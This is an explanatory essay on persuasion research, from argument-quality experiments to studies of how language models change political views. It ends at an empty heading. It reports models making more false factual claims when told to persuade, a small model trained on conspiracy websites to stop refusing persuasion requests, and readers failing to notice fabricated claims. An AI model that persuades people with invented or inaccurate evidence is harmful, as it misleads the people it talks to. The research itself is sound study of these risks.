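If Areni and Lutz were right, the classic quality effect is only a preference for attractive consequences. *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* collects evidence for this preference from several fields and calls it "perhaps the single best-supported empirical generalization about persuasion". For example, American audiences respond better to an advertisement promising that a watch will help them stand out, while Chinese audiences respond better to one promising that it will help them fit in. The paper notes that researchers have paid much less attention to the likelihood of consequences.

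The Nijmegen researchers van Enschot, Hustinx and Hoeken suspected that the exam arguments also differed in likelihood and that ordinary readers had overlooked this. In *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'*, two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, assessed all 18 arguments using Schellens and Verhoeven's method, which sorts arguments into types, such as arguments from authority or from cause to effect, and gives each type its own *critical questions*. For an argument from authority, one question is whether the authority is qualified on the matter. For an argument that explains an observed result, one is whether other explanations are plausible. An argument is better if more of its questions have satisfactory answers.

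The strong arguments did better overall, but even they failed some questions. For example, the judges noted that grades at Duke could have risen because students no longer wasted time on irrelevant subjects. The table gives the percentage of answers that counted for or against the arguments; the rest were neutral.

| Answers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| In the argument's favour, on likelihood | 54.8% | 35.3% |
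| In the argument's favour, on desirability | 34.8% | 36.1% |
| Against the argument, on likelihood | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| Against the argument, on desirability | 0.0% | 10.7% |

The strong arguments were better on both components. On desirability, the only difference was that they received no unfavourable answers, while on likelihood they received more favourable answers and fewer unfavourable ones. There were only two judges, and they probably knew which arguments Petty and Cacioppo had called strong. Still, most of the flaws they found, such as generalising from one friend's career, are easy to see once someone points them out. The researchers concluded that the flaws in likelihood were real and that Areni and Lutz's participants had missed them.

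### Weakening only the evidence

If readers overlook these flaws, then adding more of them to a message should not make it less persuasive. Van Enschot and colleagues tested this on 60 Nijmegen students, using an article about a new oral exam for graduates. Half of the students read that their own university would introduce it the following year, and half that Leiden would introduce it in about ten years. Every article promised the same three benefits, so desirability stayed fixed, but the evidence was either good or poor:

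| Promised benefit | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grades rise by 34% | They rose at a university that introduced the exam | The same, but the university also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in that period |
| Teaching improves | The Ministry of Education reports it | A teacher reports that teachers like himself have improved |
| Starting salaries rise | Examples from two universities | One example from a hotel and catering school |

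The quality of the evidence had no detectable effect on the students' attitudes, whether or not the exam would affect them. The students spent three minutes listing their thoughts, and only 2 of the 302 thoughts concerned a flaw in the evidence. Half of the students had read good evidence and had few flaws to mention, but 2 is very few even for the roughly 150 thoughts from the other half. Students who listed more positive thoughts liked the exam more, so the thoughts did reflect their attitudes.

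These results show more about what came to the students' minds than about whether the evidence influenced them. With 30 readers per version, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. That is roughly the average difference between strong and weak arguments in the 1981 experiment, whose arguments also differed in desirability. An effect of likelihood alone could be half that size and still matter, and this experiment would probably have missed it. Among the students whom the exam would affect, there were only 15 readers per version, so an effect would have had to be about one standard deviation to have a similar chance of being detected.

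The thought lists are more informative, though a student may have had a thought that she didn't list. She could have noticed that the teacher was praising himself and discounted what he said, but then written about how much she dreaded an oral exam instead. The researchers found some sign that dread dominated. Students facing the exam listed fewer positive thoughts than the others, and some rated the exam sensible and good but also unwanted and unpleasant.

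### Varying both components

Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken (2006) then ran a larger experiment that also varied desirability. They told 120 first-year students that they were helping the university newspaper assess an article about a new oral exam for the bachelor's degree. In the desirable versions, the exam led to better grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries. In the undesirable versions, it led to more fear of failure, lectures that ran fifteen minutes longer, and more frequent job changes. The evidence for each consequence was either good, such as a large study, or poor, such as the testimony of one graduate who thought she owed her distinction to the exam, which was used to support the claim about better grades.

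Students rated the exam on a 7-point scale. Those who read about desirable consequences gave it 3.96 on average, and those who read about undesirable ones gave it 3.51, a statistically significant difference. The average was 3.87 with good evidence and 3.60 with poor evidence, a difference that was not significant. The students listed 123 thoughts about the desirability of the consequences and only 22 about how well the evidence supported them. How soon the exam would affect them made no difference to either result, contrary to the elaboration likelihood model's prediction. But the students who expected to take it reported being only slightly more involved, 2.57 against 2.30 on a 5-point scale, so this was a weak test of that prediction.

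Hustinx and colleagues concluded that readers' attitudes depended mainly on desirability, but the averages alone don't establish this. The effect of evidence, 0.27 points, was more than half as large as the effect of desirability, 0.45 points. Judging by the paper's test statistics, the true effect of evidence could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7, so it could be as large as the effect of desirability. The effect of desirability was significant and the effect of evidence was not, but the experiment did not show that the two effects differ.

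The researchers checked whether students could see the difference in evidence. When asked after the article how likely each consequence was, students who had read good evidence did not rate the consequences as more likely. The researchers wondered whether the evidence didn't differ enough or students had forgotten it by then. They gave the article to another 120 students and put the questions directly after each argument. These students rated the consequences as more likely when the evidence was good (2.91 versus 2.55 on a 5-point scale), so readers could see the difference when they had a reason to look for it.

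It was also small. The same students rated the desirable consequences 4.15 and the undesirable ones 2.04, a gap almost six times as large. An experiment that varies desirability much more than likelihood will tend to find a larger effect of desirability, however carefully people read.

The design has a further problem, which the expectancy-value formula brings out. Good evidence that an exam raises salaries should increase support for it, but good evidence that it causes fear of failure should reduce support. Averaging over both kinds of consequence mixes these opposite effects. As a rough calculation, we can recode the second group's ratings so that desirability runs from −2 to +2 and likelihood from 0 to 1. Each consequence then contributes this much to the attitude of a reader who follows the formula:

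| Consequence | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 0.48 × 1.15 = 0.55 | 0.39 × 1.15 = 0.45 |
| Undesirable | 0.48 × −0.96 = −0.46 | 0.39 × −0.96 = −0.37 |

The average effect of desirability on this reader is about 0.9. The average effect of evidence is almost zero, because the gain of 0.10 in the top row and the loss of 0.09 in the bottom row nearly cancel out. So a reader who took full account of the evidence would show much the same pattern that Hustinx and colleagues interpreted as insensitivity to it. A better test would use only desirable consequences and measure whether good evidence for them persuades more than poor evidence. The 2002 experiment ran this test, but with only 60 students.

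Together, the two experiments make it likely that readers of an article think much more about whether a consequence would be good than about whether it would happen. They don't show how much the evidence affected readers' conclusions.

### Flaws that readers do notice

Interviews with 108 people without training in argumentation rule out the explanation that the thought lists reflect most people not knowing how to judge evidence. In *Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments*, Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017) asked them to imagine applying for a job as a minister's speechwriter. They had to think up a strong and a weak argument for a claim, rank several other arguments, and explain their choices.

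Their explanations resembled the critical questions of argumentation theory. All 24 people who judged arguments from authority considered whether the source was an expert, and 22 considered whether it was trustworthy. One objected to citing well-known footballers in support of nuclear energy because they were known for football. Another preferred a professor who had no stake in the outcome. All 22 people who judged arguments from consequences considered how desirable the consequence was, and 20 considered whether the measure would bring it about. One doubted that a social work placement would do much to stop teenagers dropping out of school. When people have to compare arguments and defend their ranking, they consider likelihood almost as often as desirability.

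The same group also ran experiments to test whether people also apply these standards without being prompted, asking them only how far they accepted a claim. In *Arguing about desirable consequences* (2012), Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens gave 235 people 30 claims that some consequence was desirable, each with a supporting argument that met the standards for its type or broke one of them. Most kinds of flaw made the claims less convincing. In *Arguing about the likelihood of consequences* (2014), Hoeken, Šorm and Schellens asked 196 people to rate 30 claims that an action would have a certain outcome, and seven of the nine kinds of flaw made the claims less convincing.

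In their summary of this work, Schellens and colleagues report that acceptance fell when the source was untrustworthy or out of date, when there were too few examples, and when the stated cause was not enough to produce the effect. It did not always fall when the source lacked expertise or the proposed measure was ineffective, possibly because those differences were too subtle. Some of the flaws that reduced acceptance closely resemble flaws in the exam articles, such as the teacher's interest in praising his own work.

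Readers might respond to a flaw in one setting and not the other for at least two reasons. The first is the argument's prominence. People in the later experiments rated a series of claims, each with its supporting argument, whereas the students read a newspaper article that mixed the evidence with details of the new exam. Hustinx and colleagues cite other work by Hoeken in which readers distinguished strong arguments from weak ones when the arguments stood alone but not when other information surrounded them.

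But surrounding text does not always hide the evidence. *The Perceived And Actual Persuasiveness Of Different Types Of Inductive Arguments* (1998) describes an experiment in which 324 people read a newspaper article about a mayor who wanted to build a cultural centre and claimed it would make a profit within four years. People believed this more when he cited the average result of 27 centres in towns of different sizes than when he cited one centre in Groningen, a much larger city with a university. The kind of argument accounted for only about 3% of the variation in belief. Some council members in the article had already doubted that the centre would pay for itself, which probably drew readers' attention to the evidence on that point.

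The second reason is that the experiments measured different things. Those that found an effect asked people whether they accepted the claim the argument supported, while the exam experiments asked people whether they wanted the exam. Someone can decide that the evidence for higher salaries is poor and barely change her mind about the exam, because she cares more about having to face a panel of examiners. In the expectancy-value formula, she has lowered *b* for one consequence while a different consequence dominates the sum. Argument quality can therefore affect people's beliefs about what a policy would do even when an experiment finds no effect on their support for it.

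### Four versions of an AI message

When a researcher asks a language model to write the best and the worst case for a policy, the best case will probably have more attractive consequences as well as better evidence. If it persuades more people, the quality effect may show only that people prefer attractive promises. That preference is sensible, but it doesn't protect readers from promises of benefits that the policy won't deliver. If raters reward desirable consequences and overlook poor evidence, training on their approval will favour messages that promise a great deal. A model can always choose a more attractive consequence, even when no better evidence exists.

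To separate the two components, the researcher needs four versions of the message. She could take a proposal to lower the speed limit on residential streets and write one text, with an introduction, a description of the policy and a closing appeal that never change. She then swaps only the consequence and the evidence:

| Consequence | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Very desirable | Injuries to children fell by a fifth in 40 towns that lowered the limit, and stayed the same in 40 similar towns that did not | Injuries to children fell by a fifth in one town that lowered the limit and closed its main road to lorries in the same month |
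| Mildly desirable | Damage to lampposts fell by a fifth in 40 towns that lowered the limit, and stayed the same in 40 similar towns that did not | Damage to lampposts fell by a fifth in one town that lowered the limit and closed its main road to lorries in the same month |

Editing one text is safer than asking the model for four, because separately written texts will also differ in other ways. Both consequences should be good, so that better evidence never counts against the proposal. They should also be about equally believable before anyone reads the evidence. Promising a 90% fall in injuries instead of a 20% fall would make the consequence more desirable but also less plausible.

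Imagine two readers who both rate fewer injured children +4 and fewer damaged lampposts +1. The first takes the evidence into account and considers a consequence 80% likely after good evidence and 40% likely after poor evidence. The second ignores the evidence and considers every consequence 60% likely. By the formula, the message adds the following to their support:

| Version | Reader who weighs evidence | Reader who ignores evidence |
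|---|---|---|
| Children, good evidence | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Children, poor evidence | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Lampposts, good evidence | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Lampposts, poor evidence | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the researcher compared only the first version with the last, she would find a quality effect of 2.8 for one reader and 1.8 for the other, and might conclude that both respond to good arguments. She can distinguish them by comparing good and poor evidence about children, which gives an effect of 1.6 for the first reader and none for the second. The same comparison for lampposts gives only 0.4 even for the reader who weighs evidence, because little is at stake. An experiment with a trivial benefit could therefore miss people's sensitivity to evidence, so the researcher should assign most participants to the two versions about children.

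A separate group should rate how desirable and how likely each consequence is, immediately after reading about it, to confirm that both components differ as intended and by comparable amounts. The main participants should not answer these questions while reading, because the questions would direct them to flaws they might otherwise miss. After the message, they should report both whether they expect fewer injuries and whether they support the lower limit. If the evidence changes what they expect but not what they support, they have noticed its quality, but their view of the policy depends on something else. If it changes neither, they may have overlooked the evidence. The researcher can test this by moving it from the middle of the text to its own paragraph and seeing whether an effect appears.

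## Model size as a stand-in for argument quality in 24 language models

Asking language models of different sizes to argue for the same position seems to be an easier way to vary argument quality than editing the evidence in a single text. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models generally do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so they presumably write better arguments. If their messages also change more minds, one possible explanation is that people are responding to better reasons.

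This conclusion assumes that larger models' arguments are better and that nothing else about their messages makes them more persuasive. An experiment that measures only model size and belief change tests neither assumption. Larger models have been more persuasive in some large experiments, but in the most detailed one, the most likely reason is that small models often failed to write an argument at all.

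### 720 messages on ten issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, compared 24 models. Twenty-two were openly available and had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained all 22 on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions, so that differences in later training would not be mistaken for effects of size. They had to use the other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, as released. These were among the strongest models of early 2024. Their developers had not disclosed their sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters each. Assuming a trillion or more gave similar results.

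Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college or requiring Medicaid recipients to work, for a total of 720 messages. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults took part. About three-quarters of them read one AI message, 5% read a message by a human, and the rest read nothing. All participants then rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100.

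A message from a model of average size moved people 5.77 points towards its position (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count. One such unit means multiplying the size by about 2.7, so it is easier to restate the slope for a tenfold increase:

1.26 × ln 10 = 1.26 × 2.303 ≈ 2.9 points

The confidence interval for this figure runs from about 1.5 to 4.3 points. Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points, whether from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters or from 70 billion to 140 billion, so each additional parameter adds less as models grow.

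The returns may diminish even faster than this. Between 7 billion and 300 billion parameters, the slope predicts a gain of 1.26 × ln(300/7) ≈ 4.7 points. Yet Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-7B. A curve that levels off at large sizes fitted the data somewhat better than the logarithmic one, and it predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than 1 point over one with 300 billion. But the researchers had not planned to fit this curve, and another that fitted only slightly worse would allow much larger models to gain perhaps 5 points.

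### Failing to write an argument

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for features of the messages that might explain the advantage of larger models. They measured length, variety of vocabulary, readability, moral language and emotional language, and none of these significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Only a score they called *task completion* did. A message earned one point for mostly correct English, one for being about the assigned issue, and one for arguing for the assigned side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4's scores matched theirs 96% of the time, and the researchers used it to score the whole set.

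Larger models scored higher, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus got full marks. Models that averaged 2 points or fewer had no estimated persuasive effect, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3 points. When the researchers adjusted for the score, the association between model size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

A large model can be more persuasive than a small one even if argument quality makes no difference. Suppose a small model writes a usable argument half the time and gibberish the other half. The arguments move readers 8 points and the gibberish moves nobody, so the model's average effect is 4 points. A large model that writes equally good arguments every time averages 8 points, which makes it twice as persuasive. If the small model's failures instead argued for the wrong side and moved readers 8 points the other way, its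 average would be zero and the gap between the models would be 8 points.

Comparing incoherent text with coherent text is therefore not the same as comparing weak reasons with strong ones. Measuring the quality effect requires two messages that argue for the same position, which rules out a message that wanders off topic or takes the other side. An incoherent message gives readers hardly any reasons, so comparing it with a coherent one is much like comparing no message with a message. Someone who could not tell a good argument from a bad one would still respond more to the larger model's messages.

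Hackenburg and colleagues became more cautious about this explanation before publication. Their 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, reports the same average effect and slope as the version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, but says that size "appears to increase persuasiveness only to the extent that" it improves task completion. In the published version, they call task completion a potential *mediator*, a step through which size affects persuasion, and advise readers to treat the inference with caution.

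The caution is justified. The analysis was not preregistered, and because the score rises with model size, their effects are hard to separate with only 24 models. Size could still have a real effect even if it is no longer significant after adjusting for the score. The score may also partly measure argument quality. A model that often loses track of the topic probably reasons badly even when it stays on topic, so adjusting for the score could remove some of the effect of better reasoning.

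Adjusting for a mediator can also make a comparison misleading. A one-billion-parameter model that gets full marks probably has some compensating advantage, such as better training data, which may also make its arguments more persuasive. Comparing it with a much larger model that has the same score would then understate the benefit of size. The researchers could not rule this out because, although they assigned people to messages at random, they could not randomize the models' sizes or scores.

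Better arguments may therefore have contributed to the larger models' advantage, but the experiment provides no evidence that they did, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure whether the reasons supported the conclusion.

Claude 3 Opus and Qwen1.5-7B may have had similar results because Claude's arguments were not much better. Two hundred words on a familiar issue have room for only a few reasons, and both models may have chosen the standard ones. The similar results therefore don't show that readers failed to appreciate better arguments.

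### Scale in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three later studies that gave models more room to argue. The studies included 76,977 British adults, and those in the treatment groups mostly had conversations with a model about a political issue. The researchers measured scale by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training, which they estimated for models whose developers keep it secret. The 17 base models covered a more than 10,000-fold range of compute. The table shows how much more persuasive models became, in points on a 100-point scale, for each tenfold increase in compute.

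| Models | Gain per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models that developers trained in their own ways | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The middle row is the cleanest test because it holds *post-training*, everything a model learns after its initial training, constant. It is good evidence that scale makes models more persuasive, but not that better arguments are the reason. The smallest of these models has only half a billion parameters, and small models' trouble holding a sensible conversation could again explain part of the slope.

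The models in the bottom row, such as GPT-4o and Grok-3, are nearly all large and extensively trained for conversation. If scale helps mainly by making models coherent, persuasiveness should increase little with size among these models, and the researchers found little increase. But the interval is wide, and differences in post-training between developers may have hidden a real effect of scale.

These slopes are for compute, while the larger slope of 2.9 points in the single-message experiment is for parameter count. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated compute for the open models by multiplying the number of parameters by the amount of training text. A model with ten times the parameters therefore needs ten times the compute if the amount of text stays the same, and a hundred times if the text also grows tenfold. By the overall slope, a tenfold increase in parameters would then add between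 1.6 and 3.2 points. That range includes 2.9, so the two experiments are roughly consistent, even though they used different countries, issues and formats.

Post-training can matter more than scale. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two had the same scale. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain that large would take about 160 times the compute. The newer version also outperformed GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which had used an estimated 5 and 12 times as much compute. OpenAI may have improved GPT-4o's arguments, or it may have made the model friendlier or more likely to quote figures, and the size of the gain doesn't show which.

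Hackenburg and colleagues also made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, more persuasive. The model drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and a second program picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had used an estimated 50 times as much compute. The selection did not improve the small model's reasoning, though it may have favoured its best arguments as well as any tricks that worked.

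### Newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in 2025 for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). The chatbots argued about the minimum wage and about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. On immigration, the models in the first experiment raised support for the policy by an average of 20 percentage points, while a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. An earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 had found no clear difference between a chatbot and an advertisement. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability are making models substantially more persuasive.

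That may be true, but their comparisons between models fit it less well. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people taking its side by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Grok 4 had the smallest effect even though its developer, xAI, had reported that it scored about twice as high on a difficult expert exam as OpenAI's o3, which was released three months earlier. When the researchers told GPT-5 to rely on information, its effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0, a bigger change than the gap between Claude and Grok, although GPT-5's size and general capability were the same under both instructions.

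Chen and colleagues also had a model rate what the chatbots did in 4,790 conversations. People changed their views more in conversations where the chatbot urged them to act, for example by signing a petition, but not in conversations where it cited more sources and numbers. The link with urging action could arise because chatbots suggest petitions to people who are already changing their minds. Still, the ratings provide no sign that the more persuasive conversations had better evidence.

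A smaller experiment found little advantage for a large model. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 Americans texts on ten political issues. Some texts came from versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers first trained it on conspiracy websites, to stop it refusing requests to persuade, and then on persuasive arguments. The second step increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, while texts by GPT-4 had no more effect than a neutral text. With about 167 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of GPT-4, but it is further evidence that targeted training can matter more than size.

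Other evidence links capability to persuasion more closely. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises conversations on nine controversial topics in which more capable models were considerably better at changing people's opinions, and models trained to reason did especially well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between model families, but had only three to five results for each. More capable models may well be more persuasive in general, but this correlation would have the same problem as one with size, because capable models differ from weaker ones in much more than the quality of their arguments.

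Training compute is also becoming a worse measure of capability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, initial training used to account for 90–99% of training compute, and increasing it reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now gain much from other methods, such as training a model on another model's output or training it to reason. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than half the 2.1 × 10²⁶ that Hackenburg and colleagues assumed for GPT-4.5, a much weaker model from early 2025.

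Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times the compute of the best models of 2025 would add 1.59 points of persuasion. Since models have become far more capable without using more compute, their estimate is a poor guide to how persuasive models are now. For the same reason, if compute made no difference to persuasion among recent models, that would not show that people are indifferent to better arguments.

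### What would make size usable

Other things besides the merit of the arguments can change with model size, and some could make a message more persuasive. Larger models write more coherently. They may also write more when there is no length limit. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the typical chatbot wrote 757 words to the participant's 68. Larger models may also cite more facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. Training also affects whether a model complies with a request to persuade, so if larger models were trained differently, a difference in compliance could be mistaken for an effect of size.

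Larger models do not reliably make better arguments. The Decoder reported that in the conversation studies, GPT-4.5 was less accurate than the older and smaller GPT-3.5, and that over 30% of GPT-4.5's statements were rated inaccurate in fact-checking. If a larger model like this persuades more people, it may be doing so with worse support for its position.

To use size as a test, researchers would need to measure directly how well each message is argued. Raters could judge whether the evidence is relevant, accurate and sufficient for the conclusion, without knowing which model wrote the message or how many people it persuaded. Otherwise they might rate a famous model too generously or assume that a persuasive message is well argued. The researchers should set aside messages that are incoherent, off topic or on the wrong side. They could then check whether larger models' remaining messages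 are better argued, and whether the better-argued ones change more minds.

Researchers could do much of this with the 720 messages from the first experiment, which Hackenburg and colleagues have made public. Comparing messages by the same model would be more informative than comparing models. Each model wrote three messages for each position, so a researcher could see whether the best-argued of the three was also the most persuasive, with the model's size and training held constant. After allowing for the model and the issue, the effects of individual messages still had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, compared with about 1 point for models of the same size, which leaves plenty of variation to explain.

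On average, only about 27 people read each AI message, too few to say much about any single message, but the 240 sets of three messages can be combined. A link between the ratings and persuasion would be much better evidence of reason-responsiveness than the slope for model size. It would still be a correlation, because the quality of the evidence was not randomly assigned, and a message with better evidence may also be clearer or more vivid.

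## Political conversations with AI: the number of facts and their accuracy

Factual accuracy is one part of argument quality that researchers can judge without asking whether a message persuaded anyone. In their *Levers* experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models of different sizes and varied how the models argued. They checked 466,769 factual claims from about 91,000 conversations on 707 political issues. When models made more claims, they tended to be more persuasive, and a larger share of their claims tended to be false.

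The researchers assigned each conversation one of eight strategies at random. The *information* prompt told the model to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. Five others told it to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, point out that other people agree, use deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing), or argue as British parliamentarians do. Another described all of these and let the model choose. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible.

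### Counting and checking the claims

GPT-4o extracted the checkable claims from every message. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. They call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its *information density*, although it is a total and not a rate per word.

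To test this procedure, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages and rated their accuracy by hand. Their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their accuracy scores at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This is good agreement, but the choice of messages inflates it somewhat. The researchers chose messages that ranged evenly from no claims to ten and from very inaccurate to very accurate, and such varied messages are easier to rank than typical ones. All 198 also came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

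A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the levels are right, since a checker who scored every claim 10 points too low would still produce scores that correlate perfectly with the correct ones. The overall figure of 81% accurate claims is therefore less certain than the differences between conditions. Accuracy is also only part of quality. A true claim can be irrelevant or misleading and still count towards information density.

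### More claims, fewer of them accurate

The information prompt worked best, moving people 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt moved people only about 1.4 points more than the basic one. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

Across the eight prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). They assigned the prompts at random, so the prompts must have caused the differences in persuasion, but perhaps not through the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also write more, sound more expert, or keep closer to the issue than one telling a story.

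Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions in the experiments, which differed in model, training, prompt and personalisation. They first predicted each condition's average number of claims, then tested how much that number improved predictions of people's final attitudes. They compared this improvement with the largest that any prediction based on the conditions could achieve. The 44% therefore describes differences between conditions, not why one person changed her mind and another did not, most of which has nothing to do with the condition.

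Accuracy usually fell when information density rose. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 56% and 70% in one study and 72% and 82% in another. Other changes to the models had these effects:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
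| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Choosing replies by predicted belief change (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Instruction to fabricate (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

A falling share of accurate claims can hide a rising number of them. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Multiplying by the shares above gives a rough breakdown:

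| Prompt | Accurate claims | Inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 25 × 0.62 ≈ 16 | 25 × 0.38 ≈ 10 |
| Other | 10 × 0.78 ≈ 8 | 10 × 0.22 ≈ 2 |

The information prompt roughly doubled the number of true claims and more than quadrupled the number of false ones, so even someone who responded only to the true claims would have had reason to change her mind more.

### Responding to evidence or to its amount

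People may, then, have been weighing the evidence. Sixteen relevant facts about rail nationalisation usually make a better case than eight, so they should persuade a careful listener more. But people may also have been responding to how much evidence there seemed to be. A listener who examines none of the facts can still take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Sixteen worthless claims would then persuade her as much as sixteen good ones, and her change of mind would not be reason-responsive.

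Judging a case by how many points it lists makes some sense when the speaker is human, because people with a good case can usually find more to say for it. It works much less well with a language model, which can produce a long list for either side of almost any issue in seconds.

Petty and Cacioppo showed in 1984 that people sometimes use this shortcut. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, they gave students three or nine arguments for a proposal, either all strong or all weak. Students whom the proposal would not affect agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. For students whom it would affect, extra arguments increased agreement only if they were strong. In the *Levers* conversations, people talked to the model for about nine minutes on average, although they could have stopped after two exchanges, so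 they were probably paying attention. But they had not chosen the issue, and many may have had little at stake in it.

Later experiments suggest that people with little at stake don't simply count arguments either. In *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), Obermaier and Koch compared one strong argument with the same argument preceded by three or four weaker ones. They chose unfamiliar topics of low personal relevance, such as renovating a swimming pool in a particular town. The weaker arguments were based on less desirable benefits. For example, a strong argument for an annual health check was that it can detect heart disease early, and a weak one was that participants would receive a free video about cholesterol. The table gives average attitudes on a 5-point scale.

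| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With weaker arguments added |
|---|---|---|
| Renovate a cultural centre | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Reroute a railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Renovate a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Annual health check, clearly weak additions | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| Annual health check, moderate additions | 3.56 | 4.07 |

In three of the four experiments, adding clearly weak arguments reduced support. People seem to have averaged the arguments instead of adding them up. For the railway, average support was 2.70 with the weak arguments alone and 3.75 with the strong argument alone, and support with the combined message was between the two.

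The cultural centre was an exception, which Obermaier and Koch afterwards attributed to readers having rated its supposedly weak arguments as middling. They then tested this explanation in the health-check experiment, where adding moderate arguments helped and adding clearly weak ones hurt, as they had predicted. The groups were small (36 to 62 people each), so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the pattern is hard to explain if readers were only counting arguments.

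People who discount weak arguments may not discount an AI system's false claims. A free video is obviously a poor reason to visit a hospital, but an invented statistic about hospital waiting times may look as strong as a real one. If people average the apparent strength of the arguments they hear, a model can raise the average by inventing impressive evidence.

More recent evidence suggests that people seldom notice when a model does this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in text conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate claims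 were.

In the same study, the researchers limited some AI systems to the length and speed of the debaters' replies. This cut the average number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced persuasion by 4.2 points, which made the AI about as persuasive as coached debaters. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

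Judging by these figures, the number of claims seems to matter more than their accuracy, but with 13 groups the difference between the figures is uncertain. Errors in fact-checking would also make the number of accurate claims a worse predictor of persuasion, even if only true claims persuaded anyone. The researchers suggest that each claim may persuade a little, that a longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular person cares about, or that people may treat the number of arguments as a cue. They say they cannot distinguish these explanations with their data. In the first two explanations, people respond to the content of the claims, though not necessarily to whether they are true.

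The elaboration likelihood model holds that attitudes based on cues fade faster than those based on thinking about arguments. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans had, which counts against the idea that its long messages persuaded people mainly by discouraging them from thinking. But both remaining effects were so small that the comparison is imprecise, and people may have relied on the same cues with both kinds of persuader.

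### The instruction to fabricate

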